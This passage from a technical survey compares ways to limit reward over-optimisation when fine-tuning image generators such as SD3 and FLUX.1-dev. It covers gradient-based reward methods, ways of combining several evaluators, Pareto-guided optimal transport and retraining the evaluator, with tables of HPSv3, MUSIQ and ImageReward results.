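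Like the target in Adjoint Matching, this target adds a reward correction to the pretrained generator's prediction, which keeps the student near the pretrained model at every step. The method also sets α to zero at noise levels of 0.2 and below, so the reward doesn't directly act on the steps that determine fine detail. Either safeguard could reduce exploitation even with an ordinary reward gradient, but the published ablations don't test them separately.

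Feng and colleagues compared the method with ReFL, AlignProp and the policy-gradient method Flow-GRPO. The table shows the runs that used HPSv3 as the reward. MUSIQ is a separate network that rates image quality without reading the prompt.

| Training method | HPSv3, SD3 Medium | MUSIQ, SD3 Medium | HPSv3, FLUX.1-dev | MUSIQ, FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.55 | 73.2 | 9.89 | 72.9 |
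| ReFL | 10.84 | 67.0 | 12.00 | 56.8 |
| AlignProp | 11.20 | 68.1 | 11.83 | 59.4 |
| Flow-GRPO | 10.26 | 74.3 | 12.06 | 75.9 |
| Latent Reward Registers | 11.57 | 74.9 | 12.38 | 74.4 |

On FLUX.1-dev, ReFL and Flow-GRPO finished with almost the same HPSv3 score, but ReFL's MUSIQ rating was 19 points lower. This fits the Pinterest team's suspicion that direct access to the reward gradient makes exploitation worse. However, ReFL also trains only the late steps, and the two methods use different samplers, so these differences could also explain the gap. The registers reached the highest HPSv3 scores without a similar drop in MUSIQ, so following a gradient is not enough on its own to cause the drop.

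The results with ImageReward as the reward are less favourable to the registers. On Stable Diffusion 3, ReFL raised ImageReward from 1.183 to 1.678 and MUSIQ from 73.2 to 75.0. The registers raised ImageReward only to 1.444 and lowered MUSIQ to 72.1. No people rated the outputs in any of these comparisons. This is a serious gap because quality measures that ignore the prompt did poorly at recognising malformed images in the tests described earlier.

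Feng and colleagues report that the new method reached the same HPSv3 scores as Flow-GRPO in 14 to 33 times fewer GPU hours. They don't say whether this includes training the registers, which a developer must do for each new generator. They also don't compare GPU hours with ReFL or AlignProp, which are probably more relevant comparisons for speed because they also use gradients.

The same correction can guide a frozen generator during sampling. On Stable Diffusion 3, it raised the HPSv3 score from 8.55 to 10.70. Corrections of the same relative size in the direction of ordinary text guidance gave a score of 8.50, so the improvement depends on the direction the registers provide.

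### Combining several evaluators

An image that exploits one evaluator may not exploit another, so developers often optimise several at once. There are three common ways to combine the scores r₁, …, r_K. One can take their mean m, take their minimum, or subtract a penalty for disagreement, m − λs, where s is their standard deviation. Suppose three evaluators, rescaled to comparable units, score three images, and λ = 1:

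| Image | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good picture | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| An exploit of one evaluator | 3.0, 0.1, −0.2 | 0.97 | −0.20 | −0.48 |
| An exploit of all three | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Of the three rules, only the mean ranks the one-evaluator exploit above the good picture. All three rank the shared exploit first.

The rules also produce different gradients. The mean averages the evaluators' gradients. If their errors point in independent directions, the combined error is √K times smaller than that of one evaluator, while the part they share keeps its full size. The minimum follows only the lowest-scoring evaluator, so its gradient can switch abruptly from one evaluator to another during training. With the disagreement penalty, evaluator k's gradient has the weight

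(1/K)(1 − λ(r_k − m)/s)

For the one-evaluator exploit, the weights are −0.14, 0.53 and 0.60, so the optimiser lowers the outlying evaluator's score. This is useful if that evaluator is wrong, but harmful if it is the only one to detect a real improvement.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules on language models in 2023 and found that the minimum and a variance penalty both reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that ensembles reduced it but did not eliminate it, because models that started from the same pretrained network tended to make the same mistakes. The common image evaluators HPSv2 and PickScore have this problem too, since both started from OpenCLIP-H.

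Evaluators for images also differ in scale and accuracy. In tests with several rewards, RSA-FT followed DRaFT in giving HPSv2 a weight of 2, the aesthetic predictor 0.05 and PickScore 10. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (PG-OT) is designed to avoid choosing such weights. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with four evaluators, CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP, and backpropagates through the last two denoising steps.

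Before training, the program generates 50 images for each prompt and scores them with all four evaluators. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every evaluator and higher on at least one. The images that no other image dominates form the prompt's Pareto frontier. During training, the program matches the score vectors of new, dominated images to those on the frontier by optimal transport, which finds the assignment with the smallest total squared distance. The gradient then moves each new image's scores toward the frontier scores assigned to it.

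The paper argues that earlier methods are prone to exploitation because they minimise C − Σwₖrₖ with the same constant C for every prompt, although prompts differ in how high their scores can go. This can't be the whole explanation, because a constant doesn't affect the gradient. With PG-OT, by contrast, the gradient weakens as an image approaches its target scores and vanishes when it reaches them. The targets are also scores that the original generator reached within 50 attempts, so they lie in the range where the evaluators are more reliable.

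A later stage of training partly gives up this protection by taking its targets from the current generator's own images, which lets the scores keep rising. Each image is matched separately to all the images that dominate it. With a single starting point, only one assignment is possible, so the optimal transport amounts to averaging the squared distances.

Before that stage, GPT-4o inspects images at fixed intervals for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the program removes the responsible evaluator and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases. The program removed CLIP and HPS, which predicted human choices 60.3% and 72.9% of the time, and kept ICT and HP, which predicted them 87.6% and 88.5% of the time. These figures may overstate how well ICT performs, because ICT and one of the two test sets come from earlier work by the same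 first author.

In the version with fixed targets, removing the weak evaluators doubled the share of images that beat the original generator on all four scores, from 7.4% to 14.9%. The later stage raised this to 17.1%. Ten annotators compared the full method with others on 300 prompts. They preferred it to the original generator 76.3% of the time, to a weighted sum of all four evaluators 79.6% of the time, and to training on HP alone 61.3% of the time. They did not compare the other methods with each other, but the figures suggest that one accurate evaluator can be better than a weighted sum that includes weak ones.

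### Retraining the evaluator

Every remedy so far leaves some of the original evaluator's errors in place. New labels for the generator's own outputs can correct them. In the earlier design example, a fitted line with a slope of 2 led the optimiser to x = 5, where the true value was −5. Adding this measurement to the data changes the best-fitting slope to −1.29, so the optimiser then decreases x.

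The new line then overcorrects, predicting 3.07 at x = 0, where the true value is 0, and even higher values for negative x. A more flexible evaluator would make better use of the new measurement, but in general, retraining removes the exploits that the generator has already found, and the next round of optimisation searches for others.

*FAIL* (2026), a method for training image generators by adversarial imitation, keeps the preference evaluator frozen but adds a discriminator that continues to learn. In its experiments, following the gradient of a frozen HPSv3 alone raised the HPSv3 score but considerably lowered results on two other benchmarks, UniGen and DPG. Adding the discriminator's loss to the reward loss reportedly prevented the drop and increased diversity.

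A discriminator needs no new human judgements, because it learns from examples of the images the generator should imitate. It is closer to a KL penalty than to a better preference model, because the log-odds of a perfect discriminator equal log(p_data(x)/p(x)), which average to −KL(p ‖ p_data) over the generator's images. The discriminator would therefore penalise grain that the example images lack, but not a golden tint that many of them have. *FAIL* describes the reward hacking problem as solved, but that claim is too strong because the method depends so heavily on its examples.

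Correcting preferences that the evaluator got wrong requires human judgements. One round with 400 prompts and five raters yields 2,000 of them. Added to ImageReward's 136,892 comparisons, they would make up about 1.4% of the data, so they would need extra weight to have much effect. Too much weight could make the evaluator less accurate on ordinary images. Updating the evaluator also means that scores from different rounds are no longer comparable, so rising scores across several rounds don't show progress, even by the evaluator's measure.

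Retraining the evaluator ends the frozen setting because it changes the objective. An error that raised the score at step 100 may lower it at step 10,000, and the KL-regularised optimum p* shifts with every new evaluator. Between updates, however, the evaluator is still frozen and the generator can exploit it. Seedance 1.0 alternates between training the generator and retraining the evaluator. The faster the optimiser, the shorter the rounds between updates need to be. A small DRaFT run takes about an hour and a half, while collecting human judgements can take days, so developers using reward gradients will often have to stop training and wait for labels.
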